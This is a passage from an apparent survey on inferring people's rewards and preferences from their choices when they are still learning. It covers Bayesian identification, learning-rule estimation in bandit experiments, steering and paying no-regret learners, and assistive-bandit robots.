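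The solution assumes that workers learn about their ability only from wages that the observer also sees, so ability can affect the decision to stay only through those wages. The observer can then count each of the 25 people who stayed after a bad year four times, so that they also stand in for the 75 who left, and the average falls to the correct $30,000. If workers also know something about their ability from the start, this reweighting is not enough. Bunting and colleagues show that the observer can still recover the model by assuming that luck and the part of ability workers don't yet know both follow bell curves.

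The method works whether workers are perfect Bayesians, look only at last year's wage, or are too optimistic. It fails if they learn from something missing from the data, such as a manager's comments.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the method recovers how wages depend on ability and how choices respond to past wages, but not what people want. Recovering preferences requires a further model of choice, including how people form beliefs from experience. Suppose the observer of the sales workers sees that all of them received a bonus in the first year. If they began with a belief of 50% that carried as much weight as one year's experience, Bayes' rule raises it to 75%, and the bonus is worth 4. If they began at 33% with the weight of three years' experience, it rises to 50%, and the bonus is worth 6. Both explanations fit the choices in both years. Data from later years would help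 distinguish them, because weakly held beliefs settle sooner.

Outcomes can also show that beliefs are wrong. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) considers an employer who hires fewer applicants from one group than from another, although workers from both groups succeed at the job half the time. The employer may underestimate the first group or may dislike it. Duraj shows that an analyst who sees choices and outcomes across a sufficiently varied set of decisions can tell whether the employer's beliefs are wrong and what they are. The result allows the employer to be wrong about the world but assumes they are Bayesian about how their own private information develops.

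### What Bayesian updating adds

If the value of money depends on what happens, a person's choices may not reveal their beliefs, even if they aren't learning. Suppose a farmer thinks a dry summer is as likely as a wet one, but a dollar is worth twice as much to them in a dry summer. This farmer will make the same small bets on the weather as one who thinks a dry summer has a 67% chance and values money equally in both. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* shows more generally that dividing the value of money in a state by some positive number, and multiplying the odds of that state by the same number, leaves every choice unchanged.

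*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that an observer can separate preferences from beliefs by assuming that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The method uses choices made under two information conditions, one strictly more informative than the other.

To see why this helps, suppose the first farmer gets a weather forecast before some summers. It moves their belief in a dry summer to 80% or 20%, equally often. An observer who thinks money is worth the same in both kinds of summer will infer from the farmer's bets that these beliefs are 89% and 33%. Those average 61%, but the same calculation gives 67% when there is no forecast.

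A Bayesian's average belief can't change in this way, because anyone who expected the forecast to lower their confidence on average would already have lowered it. So the observer must be wrong about the value of money. The two averages are equal, at 50%, only if a dollar is worth twice as much in a dry summer. Lu proves that choices under one amount of information are enough if the observer knows how the information arises, for instance how often each forecast is right.

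But the same bets fit a farmer who values money equally in all summers, starts at 67%, and moves to 89% or 33% after a forecast. This farmer is not Bayesian, and the observer would wrongly conclude that they value money more in dry summers. A third forecast of different accuracy would test the observer's account. If the account is right, the average should still be 50%. If the average differs, either the farmer is not Bayesian or something else in the model is wrong.

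There is good reason to doubt that everyone updates in this way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after recommendations from an AI system. Participants fell into different updating types, which comparisons of average behaviour had hidden. Telling people how accurate the AI was overall did not seem to change the mix of types.

Choices may not reveal whether someone is Bayesian even when the observer knows the rewards. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people decide which of two sources a sample came from. If their choices involve no randomness, a range of non-Bayesian beliefs leads to the same choices as Bayes' rule. Some randomness lets the observer identify the beliefs, as with Boltzmann experts, but a lot of it makes it hard to tell a Bayesian from a non-Bayesian.

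### Where the methods stand in 2026

Many newer "model-free" methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid modelling beliefs by using the recorded moves from one state to the next in place of a model of how the world works. This makes large problems manageable, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened as what people expected. To include learning, they would have to make the person's current beliefs part of the state, and the observer can work out those beliefs only by knowing what the person saw and how they learn from it. There is also little work on telling whether people choose badly because they plan badly or because their beliefs are wrong.

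Economists can sometimes recover part of people's preferences without knowing their beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much attention to pay before choosing. In its simplest case, an observer can recover one component of these people's reward even if their initial beliefs are wrong and the observer doesn't know them. Without knowing those beliefs, the observer can recover only certain features of another component.

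Some predictions also hold whichever explanation is right. Suppose the employer in the sales job example adds a fixed payment worth 1 in the second year. Under all three explanations in the table, the share of workers choosing the job rises from 73% to 88%. If the employer instead convinces workers that the chance of a bonus is 75%, the share stays at 73% under the first explanation, but rises to 92% under the second and 98% under the third.

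## Can the learning rule be measured separately, on tasks with known rewards?

An observer who doesn't know how a demonstrator learns could try to find out by running an experiment in which the observer sets the payoffs and sees each one. The observer would fit a learning rule to the experimental data, then use that rule to infer rewards in a situation where they are unknown.

Suppose a film viewer plays two slot machines that pay 80 cents and 30 cents on average. After plenty of practice, the viewer picks the better machine 92% of the time. If they follow the Boltzmann rule, their β is 5 per dollar. At home, once they know their own taste, they pick thrillers over documentaries 73% of the time. If β is the same for films, a thriller must be worth 20 cents more to them than a documentary. Their film choices alone could not have given this difference in cents.

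The calculation assumes that the viewer chooses in the same way in both places. If they are more careless at home, with a β of 2, the true difference is 50 cents. If the viewer is still discovering their taste, the calculation also assumes that they learn in the same way in both places.

### Reading beliefs from eye movements

Hu, Kayaba and Shum, in *Nonparametric learning rules from bandit experiments*, estimated how people learn without assuming a formula for the learning rule. Kayaba (2013), in *Essays on Learning and Econometrics*, describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-one people each played 200 rounds with two slot machines. At any time, one machine was good and paid 50 cents 70% of the time, while the other was bad and did so only 40% of the time. Otherwise the player lost 50 cents. The machines had a 15% chance of swapping roles after each round, so players had to keep learning.

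An eye tracker recorded how long players looked at each machine before choosing. Hu and colleagues treated looking time as a noisy measure of which machine the player believed was good. They allowed three beliefs (green, blue or unsure) and sorted gaze into three matching categories. They assumed that a player's gaze and choice each depend only on the player's current belief, so gaze in one round is related to gaze in the previous round only through beliefs.

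Let G be the table of probabilities of this round's gaze given the last round's, and let A be the same table for this round's gaze combined with a choice of green. Then

A G⁻¹ = B D B⁻¹.

Each column of B contains the gaze probabilities for one belief, and the diagonal matrix D contains the probability of choosing green under each belief. The observer can calculate the left-hand side from the record and then find B and D by eigenvalue decomposition, if the three beliefs lead to different choice probabilities. A similar calculation gives the probability of moving from one belief to another after a win or a loss.

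However, the calculation doesn't show which column goes with which belief. Hu and colleagues settle this by assuming that people look longer at the machine they think is good. Without this assumption, the same data would also fit players who look longer at the machine they think is bad and choose it, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair.

Gaze may also reflect how uncertain people are about an option, not just how valuable they think it is. Stojić, Orquin and colleagues found both effects in bandit tasks, in *Uncertainty in learning, choice, and visual fixation*. Uncertainty is probably less of a problem with the green and blue machines, because one is good exactly when the other is bad, so a player is equally unsure about both.

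Players who believed in a machine and chose it kept their belief about 89% of the time after a win and about 55% of the time after a loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that people are more reluctant to lower their opinion of a machine after a loss than to raise it after a win. In simulations, players using the estimated rule, a standard reinforcement learning model or a simple win-stay rule all earned a median of $13, so earnings alone would hardly distinguish these three rules. An ideal Bayesian player earned $17.

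People in bandit experiments also often stick to one of several equally good options. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* reports that a Bayesian model in which people come to underrate the options they don't choose fits this behavior better than a model with unequal learning rates.

### Letting a neural network find the rule

Neural networks can represent learning rules that no researcher has thought of. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small networks to predict a subject's next choice from its earlier choices and rewards. Each network's memory was a few numbers that it updated after every round. They tested the networks on eight datasets from six tasks.

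Networks with one to four changing quantities outperformed more than 30 standard models and their variants at predicting the choices of monkeys, rats and mice. In the three human tasks, which had 918, 1,010 and 1,961 participants, networks with 5 to 20 changing quantities worked best. The small networks also beat standard models with the same number of changing quantities in these tasks.

The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject to outperform standard models, but each person in the human tasks had made only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each individual to imitate the large one. For one typical mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. But the rule estimated for an individual then depends partly on how the others learn, which could mislead an observer whose demonstrator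 is unusual.

To infer unknown rewards, the observer would have to search for rewards under which such a network assigns high probability to the observed choices. If the network was trained only on wins and losses, its predictions are a poor guide to how the viewer responds to a film they enjoy three times as much as a win.

Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, used a network only for the learning rule and kept a simple formula for choices. They studied mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern was on, and were rewarded when they were right. In the formula, one weight measures how strongly the pattern affects the mouse's choice, and another the mouse's general preference for one side. After each trial, the network predicts how both weights will change.

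The researchers trained the network on data from some mice and tested it on others. They compared it with REINFORCE, a standard rule that strengthens a choice after a reward and, in its simplest form, changes nothing after an error. The total log-likelihood of the test choices was −60,576 with REINFORCE and −59,892 with a network that remembered earlier trials. The improvement was only about 1% but statistically clear. The fitted rule made larger changes after a run of rewarded trials, which simple REINFORCE cannot do.

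Liu and colleagues warn that binary choices only loosely constrain a flexible rule. When they retrained from different random starting points, the resulting rules fitted about equally well but differed modestly. They also had to pool data from many mice, so their result describes a typical mouse better than any particular one.

### Learning how a demonstrator plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried both steps with simulated demonstrators in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The demonstrators had fixed biases and did not learn, so the unknown was a planner rather than a learning rule. Each one moved through small mazes in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. Some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. There were twelve types in all,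 including an optimal planner and a noisy version of each planner.

The observer was given the rewards in 7,000 mazes and used them to train a neural network to plan as the demonstrator did. It then searched for the rewards that would make this network reproduce the demonstrator's policies in 1,000 other mazes. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent collected by planning optimally for the inferred rewards. It includes results for observers that were given no rewards but made various assumptions about the planner.

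| How the observer modelled the planner | Average of all 12 types | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on mazes with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network that starts out optimal, then adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
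| Exact planner, assumed close to optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Network with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Knowing some of the rewards gave the best average result, but it was only slightly better than assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Without either the known rewards or this assumption, the observer recovered almost nothing, as expected from the impossibility theorem.

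The observer could not have discovered this failure by checking predictions. Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, kept the rewards the same, and used each inferred planner and reward to predict the demonstrator's actions. For the optimal demonstrator, the network with no starting assumption had inferred the worst rewards but made the best predictions, with 72% correct compared with 62% for the network trained on known rewards.

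Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from the neural network's imprecise planning. This is true for demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner outperformed the learned one on all five biased types even though it ignored their biases. But the exact planner did very badly with some noisy demonstrators, and its average over all twelve types was lower than the learned planner's.

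### From behaviour straight to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict the reward directly, without learning a planner. On the mazes used by Shah and colleagues, the network came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator. This suggests that the earlier losses came from the difficulty of learning and inverting a planner, not from using known rewards.

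The method also worked in simulated robot tasks that the demonstrator never completed. In one test, a robot arm only reached towards where an object should go, without picking it up. An agent trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for an agent trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

This took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the agent might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks, which the agent then pursued. In a harder version, where the arm circled the wrong spot, the agent closed 78% of the distance with the full training data, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task.

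With unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that went with the same behaviour in training. This average is the best available guess, but it leaves the true reward ambiguous. Suppose the demonstrator is an expert who always pulls arm A. If arm B was worth 0.7 in half of the training tasks with this behaviour and 0.3 in the other half, the inferred value of B will be 0.5. More training data would make that average more precise but wouldn't show which value is right for this expert.

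The guarantee also requires the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. The demonstrator's biases must be the same on the tasks with unknown rewards as on the tasks with known rewards, but the observer doesn't have to describe those biases.

### Is the experimenter's payoff the subject's reward?

In these simulations, the researchers knew the demonstrator's reward because they had programmed it, but in an experiment with people or animals, they know only what they gave the subjects, not how much the subjects valued it.

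A film viewer who returns to a machine after winning a coin may want coins, or may dislike them and learn backwards, repeating actions that bring outcomes they dislike. An observer who applies the backward rule to films will conclude that the viewer least enjoys the genres they keep returning to. More experiments with known payoffs don't help, because the backward rule combined with a dislike of coins fits those results too. The observer still needs the normative assumption that the viewer wants coins.

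The subject may also respond to more than the payoff. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues studied 13 mice across 78,000 trials of the wheel-turning task, with water as the reward. Simple REINFORCE accounted for only 30% of the trial-to-trial changes in the mice's weights, but 92% when each weight had its own learning rate and its own baseline, a number that the rule subtracts from the reward, much like an aspiration level.

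Many of the fitted baselines were negative. With a baseline of −0.2, a correct choice counts as 1.2 and an error as 0.2, so the mouse becomes slightly more likely to repeat an error. Ashwood and colleagues describe this as a shift in the "effective reward". Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with their network. They suggest that it could reflect a tendency to repeat choices, forgetting, or a flaw in the model.

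It matters whether this extra 0.2 belongs to the reward or to the learning rule. Suppose a mouse can later choose between a wheel and a lever, and the observer infers effective rewards of 0.6 for the wheel and 0.5 for the lever. If the 0.2 measures how much the mouse enjoys turning wheels, the mouse is better off with the wheel. If the 0.2 is a habit that applies only to wheels, the wheel is worth 0.4 and the mouse is better off with the lever. The experimenter can't tell which is true from the record of water drops.

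Defenders of the method can reply that the observer has to assume only that the viewer prefers more money to less in the experiment, which is a much weaker assumption than one about which films the viewer prefers. The value of money need not be proportional to the amount, because a flexible rule fitted to a wide enough range of payments will include how strongly the viewer reacts to each. The observer can then express the value of a film as the payment that would have had the same effect on learning. If the viewer prefers larger payments and the rule carries over to films, this puts the films in the right order.

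Part of the assumption can also be tested. Kayaba checked that players did better than chance before studying how they learned. They won 57.1% of rounds, while random play would win 55% and the best possible strategy about 58.4%. The gain over random play is small, but at about 2.7 standard errors it is unlikely to be luck. It shows that payoffs influenced choices, since players could not otherwise have kept up with the changing machines. The players may still not have wanted to win, because a backward learner who hated winning would have won just as often. But they kept their winnings, and assuming that they liked money is safer than guessing a stranger's taste in films.

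### Does the rule carry over?

Even if the payoff is the right reward, people may learn differently on other tasks. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks, because people may have habits of thought specific to each kind of problem.

Some evidence suggests that differences in how people learn in a game carry over to their real decisions. *Learning in a Bandit Game and Technology Choice* describes a field experiment in which farmers played a bandit game. Those who gave too much weight to recent results were more likely to have adopted new crops within the previous year. But a correlation across farmers doesn't show that any one farmer has the same learning rate in the game and on the farm, which an observer of a single demonstrator needs to know.

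The general form of a rule may carry over better than its parameter values. When Ashwood and colleagues applied their model to 19 rats that compared the loudness of two tones, the model again needed baselines to explain most of the changes in behaviour. But Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, found that animals' learning rates changed during training and differed between training programmes. Liu and colleagues did not improve predictions by fitting separate networks to the first and second halves of training, though they note that a network with memory may already allow for gradual changes.

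An observer who applies learning rates measured in an experiment to a setting where they don't hold can rank rewards in the wrong order. Suppose a viewer's learning rates in the experiment are 0.3 after good news and 0.1 after bad news, but are equal when the viewer watches films. Films in a dependable genre are always worth 0.5, while in a hit-or-miss genre 60% are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The viewer learns that the hit-or-miss genre averages 0.6 and, with a β of 5, comes to choose it 62% of the time.

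Now suppose the observer knows β, the value of the dependable genre and the value of a hit, but not how often hits occur. The observer correctly infers from the 62% that the viewer's estimate for the hit-or-miss genre is 0.6. But a learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would reach that estimate if only a third of the films were hits. The observer therefore corrects for a bias that the viewer doesn't have at home, puts the hit-or-miss genre's true average at 0.33, and recommends the dependable genre instead.

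The learning rule would be more likely to carry over if the experiment were more like choosing films, for example if the viewer chose between unfamiliar genres of short films. But the observer would then no longer know the rewards, because the viewer's enjoyment of a short film is as hard to observe as their enjoyment of a long one. Paying the viewer for each choice would supply a known payoff, but the viewer might then learn about the payments instead of the films.

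## Does it help to intervene instead of only watching?

An experiment with known payoffs shows how someone learns in that experiment, but they may learn differently elsewhere. The observer could instead intervene in the situation where the rewards are unknown. If the learner's payoffs depend partly on what the observer does, the observer can vary their own moves and watch how the learner responds. The observer can also pay the learner for some choices, or decide which options the learner gets to try. Of these interventions, payments reveal the most, but only if the learner wants them.

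### Varying one's own moves

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study an observer and a learner who repeatedly choose moves at the same time. The observer knows their own payoffs but not the learner's, and knows only that the learner is no-regret. The observer wants to earn as much as they could by picking the best fixed mix of moves and letting the learner settle on its best reply. They can easily work out how to do this if they know the learner's payoffs, but Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that without this knowledge, no strategy succeeds against every no-regret learner.

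The proof uses two games. The observer's payoffs are the same in both, but the learner's differ.

| Observer's move, learner's move | Observer gets | Learner gets in game 1 | Learner gets in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, Right is always better for the learner, so the observer does best by playing Bottom every time, which earns 0.1 per round. In game 2, Left is better for the learner against Top, and Right is better against Bottom. The observer does best by playing Top slightly more than half the time. The learner then settles on Left, and the observer earns 1 whenever they play Bottom, which averages almost 0.5 per round.

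Now suppose the learner always plays Right. An observer who does well in game 1 must play Bottom in nearly every round. The observer sees the same moves in game 2, so they play Bottom there too and earn about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5. The learner has almost no regret in either game, because Right is the best reply to Bottom in both.

The observer could test the learner by playing Top for a while. In game 2 the learner can't ignore this forever without building up too much regret, but it can ignore more tests than the observer is prepared to make. Suppose there are a million rounds and the observer plans to play Top 1,000 times, which would lose them 100 in game 1. The learner in the proof sticks to Right until the observer's losses reach √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000, which would take 100,000 plays of Top, and only then switches to a standard learning algorithm. If the planned tests become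 a negligible share of the rounds as games get longer, so does this delay, and the learner still counts as no-regret.

This learner is designed to defeat one particular observer, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary learners behave this way. The theorem also relies on the observer's reluctance to lose. An observer who cared only about finding out the learner's payoffs could play Top in a random 60% of rounds throughout. A no-regret learner would eventually play mostly Right in game 1 and mostly Left in game 2.

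Even an observer who minds losing can succeed if the learner's regret has to be low at every point in the game, and not only at the end. This condition excludes the learner in the proof, which could reply wrongly for the first 100,000 rounds. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, show that against learners who meet it, the observer can find a nearly optimal strategy by keeping to each mix of moves until the learner gives its best reply. (They assume that no reply is best for only a tiny share of the possible mixes.)

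This can take a very long time. Many standard algorithms respond to average results over the whole game, so a new move has to make up most of the rounds played before the learner responds to it. If the move must make up 90% of all rounds so far, testing it takes nine times as many rounds as everything before it, and testing ten moves takes about a billion rounds. Brown and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable, although learners that adapt quickly to recent rounds don't cause it.

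In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) avoid large shifts by changing the average only slightly at a time and noting where the learner's reply changes. The time required then grows much more slowly with the number of moves, but still exponentially with the desired precision. The observer finds a strategy that no small change would improve much, but learns little about how the learner would reply to a very different strategy.

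### What the learner's replies can't show

An observer who varies their own moves still can't find out which of those moves the learner likes. Suppose the learner in game 2 gets an extra 5 whenever the observer plays Top, regardless of the learner's reply. Both replies to Top improve by the same amount, so the learner's regret is unchanged for every possible record. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that an observer who knows only that regret is low can't distinguish payoffs that differ by bonuses like this or by a positive scale factor.

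This ambiguity is harmless to an observer who wants to exploit the learner, because the learner's best replies stay the same. It is much more serious for an observer who wants to help. Playing Top every time would help this learner most, but the observer could never learn that from its replies.

### Rules that give the payoffs away

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also describe two kinds of learner whose payoffs the observer can recover. One has only two moves and always shifts its probabilities towards whichever move would have been better against the observer's last mix of moves. The observer sees these probabilities, so it can tell from two consecutive rounds which move was better.

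Suppose Left pays the learner 2 more than Right against Top, and Right pays 3 more than Left against Bottom. The observer first plays Top with probability 50%, and the learner shifts towards Right. At 75% the learner shifts towards Left, so it must be indifferent somewhere in between. Each further test halves the interval, and after ten tests the observer knows the indifference point to within about 0.1 percentage points. It is 60%, where 0.6 × 2 equals 0.4 × 3, so the observer can infer that the payoff difference between Left and Right is 1.5 times as large against Bottom as against Top.

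An observer who can choose the mix the learner faces can also choose which inequality the learner's next step will settle. Someone only watching would learn which move was better against whatever mix the learner happened to face. The method works because this learner responds immediately to the last round, unlike the stubborn learner in the proof. It is an open question whether a similar search works when the learner has more than two moves.

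The other kind of learner follows a rule called mirror ascent, whose settings the observer knows. In a common version, the learner multiplies the probability of each move by exp(η × the move's payoff in the last round), where η is a step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If η is 0.1 and one play of Top raises the odds of Left against Right from 1 to 1.22, then Left's payoff against Top must be ln(1.22)/0.1, or about 2, higher than Right's.

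The observer can recover all such differences by playing each of their own moves in turn. If the learner's updates are noisy, the observer can repeat each move and average the results, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions. The observer can't recover only those bonuses that apply equally to all replies, because rescaling the probabilities removes them.

### Paying the learner

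The observer needs to know much less about the learning rule if they can pay the learner. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang), the observer attaches a payment to each option and can change the payments every round. The observer can then find the differences in value between the options for any no-regret learner.

Suppose option A is worth 0.6 to the learner and option B is worth 0.4. The observer knows only that both values are between 0 and 1. In each round, the observer sets two payments, each between 0 and 2, that add up to 2. We can treat this as a game where the learner tries to maximize its total value plus payment, and the observer tries to minimize it.

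| Payments for A and B | Total from A | Total from B | Best the learner can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The two totals add up to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more. The observer can keep the learner from getting more than 1.5 only by making the totals equal, which requires paying 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B. These payments cancel the difference in value, so A must be worth 0.2 more than B. With more options, the payment that makes the totals equal is 1 minus the amount by which the option's value exceeds the average.

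The observer doesn't know these payments in advance but can find them with a simple rule. The observer starts by paying 1 for each option. After every round, they lower the payment for whatever the learner chose and raise the other by the same amount. For a record of 20,000 rounds, the step size that Zhang, Chen and colleagues use changes each payment by 0.005 per round. If the learner chooses A in each of the first 20 rounds, the payments reach 0.9 for A and 1.1 for the other option. The payments may then overshoot, because the learner still remembers that A did better, but their averages over the whole record will be close to 0.9 and 1.1.

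This works because the observer's rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, so the learner's average total is hardly higher than the 1.5 it would have received if the observer had paid 0.9 and 1.1 from the start. The learner also has low regret, so neither option alone would have given it much more than it got. Suppose the two regrets add up to 0.01 per round. Always choosing A would then have given the learner at most 1.51 per round, so A's average payment was at most 0.91. By the same reasoning, B's was at most 1.11. Since the two averages add up to 2, A's was also at least 0.89, and the observer can conclude that A is worth between 0.18 and 0.22 more than B.

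If the learner's regret over T rounds is at most C√T and there are m options, the number of rounds needed to bring the error down to ε is at most proportional to

(m³ + C²m²)/ε².

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve much on this scaling, because any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds. If C is 1 and ε is 0.01, that is 2,500 rounds, over which the learner may have a regret of up to 50. A learner that acts as if an option were 0.01 better than it is loses at most 25 through this mistake, so it can lose another 25 through ordinary learning and stay within the limit. The observer can't tell this learner from one for which the option really is that good.

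The measurement is expensive because the observer pays about 1 per round, the largest possible difference in value between two options. For example, a film service would have to pay its viewer, for every choice, about as much as the best film could be worth to them over the worst.

When there are several learners, the observer pays all but one to keep to chosen moves and measures the remaining learner's values. The observer still can't find out how much a learner gains from the other players' moves.

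### Why not look for the price at which the learner switches?

Paying only for B, adjusting the payment by binary search and noting when the learner switches from A can give the wrong answer, because a learner also responds to past rounds. The method would work with someone who always chose the better option immediately. Suppose A is worth 0.2 more than B per round and the learner has played 1,000 rounds without payments, so B is 200 behind in total. The observer now offers 0.3 for B, which makes it better than A by 0.1 per round. A learner that chooses the option with the higher total will need 2,000 more rounds to switch. An observer who gave up after 500 would wrongly conclude that A is worth over 0.3 more than B.

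The learner's regret may also be negative, which leaves room for later mistakes. If A is better by 0.2 for 1,000 rounds and B is better by 0.2 for the next 1,000, a learner that always chooses the better option earns 200 more than either option alone would have given. It could then spend another 1,000 rounds choosing an option that is worse by 0.2 before its regret rose above zero. Low regret therefore implies nothing about its choices in those rounds. The method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoids this problem because the observer's own low regret keeps the learner from earning much more than a fixed choice would.

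Binary search works again if the learner sees a new signal, such as a different screen colour, whenever the payments change, provided the learner has low regret for each signal separately. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses a similar idea to narrow down the differences in value by repeated halving. The number of rounds in its bound grows in proportion to the number of options rather than its cube, so with ten options that factor is 10 instead of 1,000. The paper also extends the method to games with several moves in sequence, where the observer sees only what actually happened.

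This improvement requires a stronger assumption about memory, namely that the learner keeps a separate record for each signal and updates it only when that signal appears. Software can do this, but a person who has learned that a machine pays well is unlikely to start learning afresh when the screen changes color.

### What the payments take for granted

These results assume that the learner wants the payments and pursues them competently, so they do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A learner that prefers B, dislikes money and reliably acts against both preferences would make the same choices as the original learner, whatever the observer pays. The low-regret assumption rules out this learner because, if the observer kept both payments at 1, the learner would settle on A and lose 0.2 per round by its own standards.

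This assumption must also hold for payments the observer never tries. In the actual record, the payments make both options worth about the same on average, so even the negated learner has almost no regret. The record therefore gives the observer no reason to reject that learner.

The observer can detect some other failures. If the learner ignores payments and always chooses A, the payment for A will fall to 0 and the payment for B will rise to 2. These payments would imply that A is worth 2 more than B, which is impossible if both values are between 0 and 1. The same happens if the learner dislikes money but otherwise does what it wants, since every cut in A's payment makes A more attractive.

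Payments also let the observer measure the difference in money, for example that A is worth 20 cents more than B. If the learner cares only half as much about money, the payments will settle at 0.8 and 1.2, and the measured difference will be 40 cents. That is still the correct difference in price, but a wealthy viewer who would need 40 cents to give up a film doesn't necessarily enjoy it more than a poorer viewer who would need 20.

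The learner must also pursue payments in the same way as everything else. Suppose a smoker turns down $4 to skip a cigarette but accepts $6. These choices fit two explanations. The smoker may be choosing well, in which case the cigarette is worth about $5 to them. Or they may want to quit but give in to cravings, in which case the $5 measures the strength of the craving, and a helper who treated it as a preference would offer them more cigarettes.

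### Choosing what the learner tries

A helper that can't pay the learner may still be able to control what the learner experiences. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a person plays slot machines through a robot. The person suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to pull, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only the suggestions and tries to maximize the person's total payout.

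The robot's task is easy if the person already knows the payouts and suggests the best machine more often than any other. The robot can pull whichever machine the person has suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit, however long they play.

The same robot can fail completely when the person is still learning. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5, and a new one pays 1 with 70% probability and nothing otherwise. The person tries the new machine first, and always suggests the one with the best average so far. If the new machine pays nothing on that first try, which has a 30% chance of happening, the person suggests the old one from then on. The robot takes this as evidence that the old machine is better and keeps pulling it, so neither discovers the mistake, and they lose 0.2 per round on average forever.

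A robot that expects the person to learn can avoid this by pulling every machine now and then, whatever the person suggests. The new machine's average will then approach 0.7, the person will start suggesting it, and the robot can follow. If the robot makes these extra pulls increasingly rare but never stops, the average loss per round goes to zero. This works as long as the person suggests the machine with the best average more often than any other. The robot can find the best machine without seeing any payouts, because its extra pulls give the person a well-founded opinion of every machine.

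A person who learns badly may even be easier to help than one who learns well. Someone who follows win-stay, lose-shift never settles on the best machine unless it always pays. But each of their suggestions shows whether the last pull paid, because they suggest the same machine again only after a win. A robot programmed with this rule can infer the payouts and run the best available bandit algorithm on them. If the person actually followed the reversed rule, the robot would mistake every win for a loss and steer them towards the worse machine.

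The robot is limited by how much it can learn from the suggestions. To choose the best of 16 machines with at most a 5% chance of error, it needs at least 2.8 bits of information about which is best. In simulations, learners whose first five suggestions carried more information had lower regret when helped (correlation −0.82).

### Helpers that expect an expert

The researchers tested these ideas with simulated people who played four machines for 50 rounds. They trained neural networks to act as the robot for a particular kind of person. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

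| How the person learns | Robot trained for this learner | Robot trained for someone who knows the payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index, a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five learners did worse with a robot trained for an expert than alone. Robots trained for the learner they were assisting helped every learner except the one that already played almost perfectly. A perfect robot would have copied that learner's suggestions, but the training was only approximate. With a robot trained for it, the regret of win-stay, lose-shift fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

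The researchers also tested inference without any help. For all five learners, after only five choices, an observer who assumed the learner was an expert gave the true payouts a lower probability density than an observer who knew the learning rule. For three of the learners, the observer who assumed an expert gave the true payouts a lower density than before seeing any choices.

Training a robot for the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. A robot trained for Thompson sampling worsened the result of the learner in the first row by 2.18. But the robot trained for that learner improved the results of all four learners that had room to improve, so a robot may not always need to know the learner's exact rule. All these tests used simple algorithms in place of people, and it is unclear which robot would help a real person most.

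In another version, the robot either pulled a machine itself or let the person choose. A robot that modeled the person as a learner first pulled the machines about equally often, so that the person could form an opinion of each. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the machine they seemed to prefer. A robot that modeled the person as an expert skipped the first stage.

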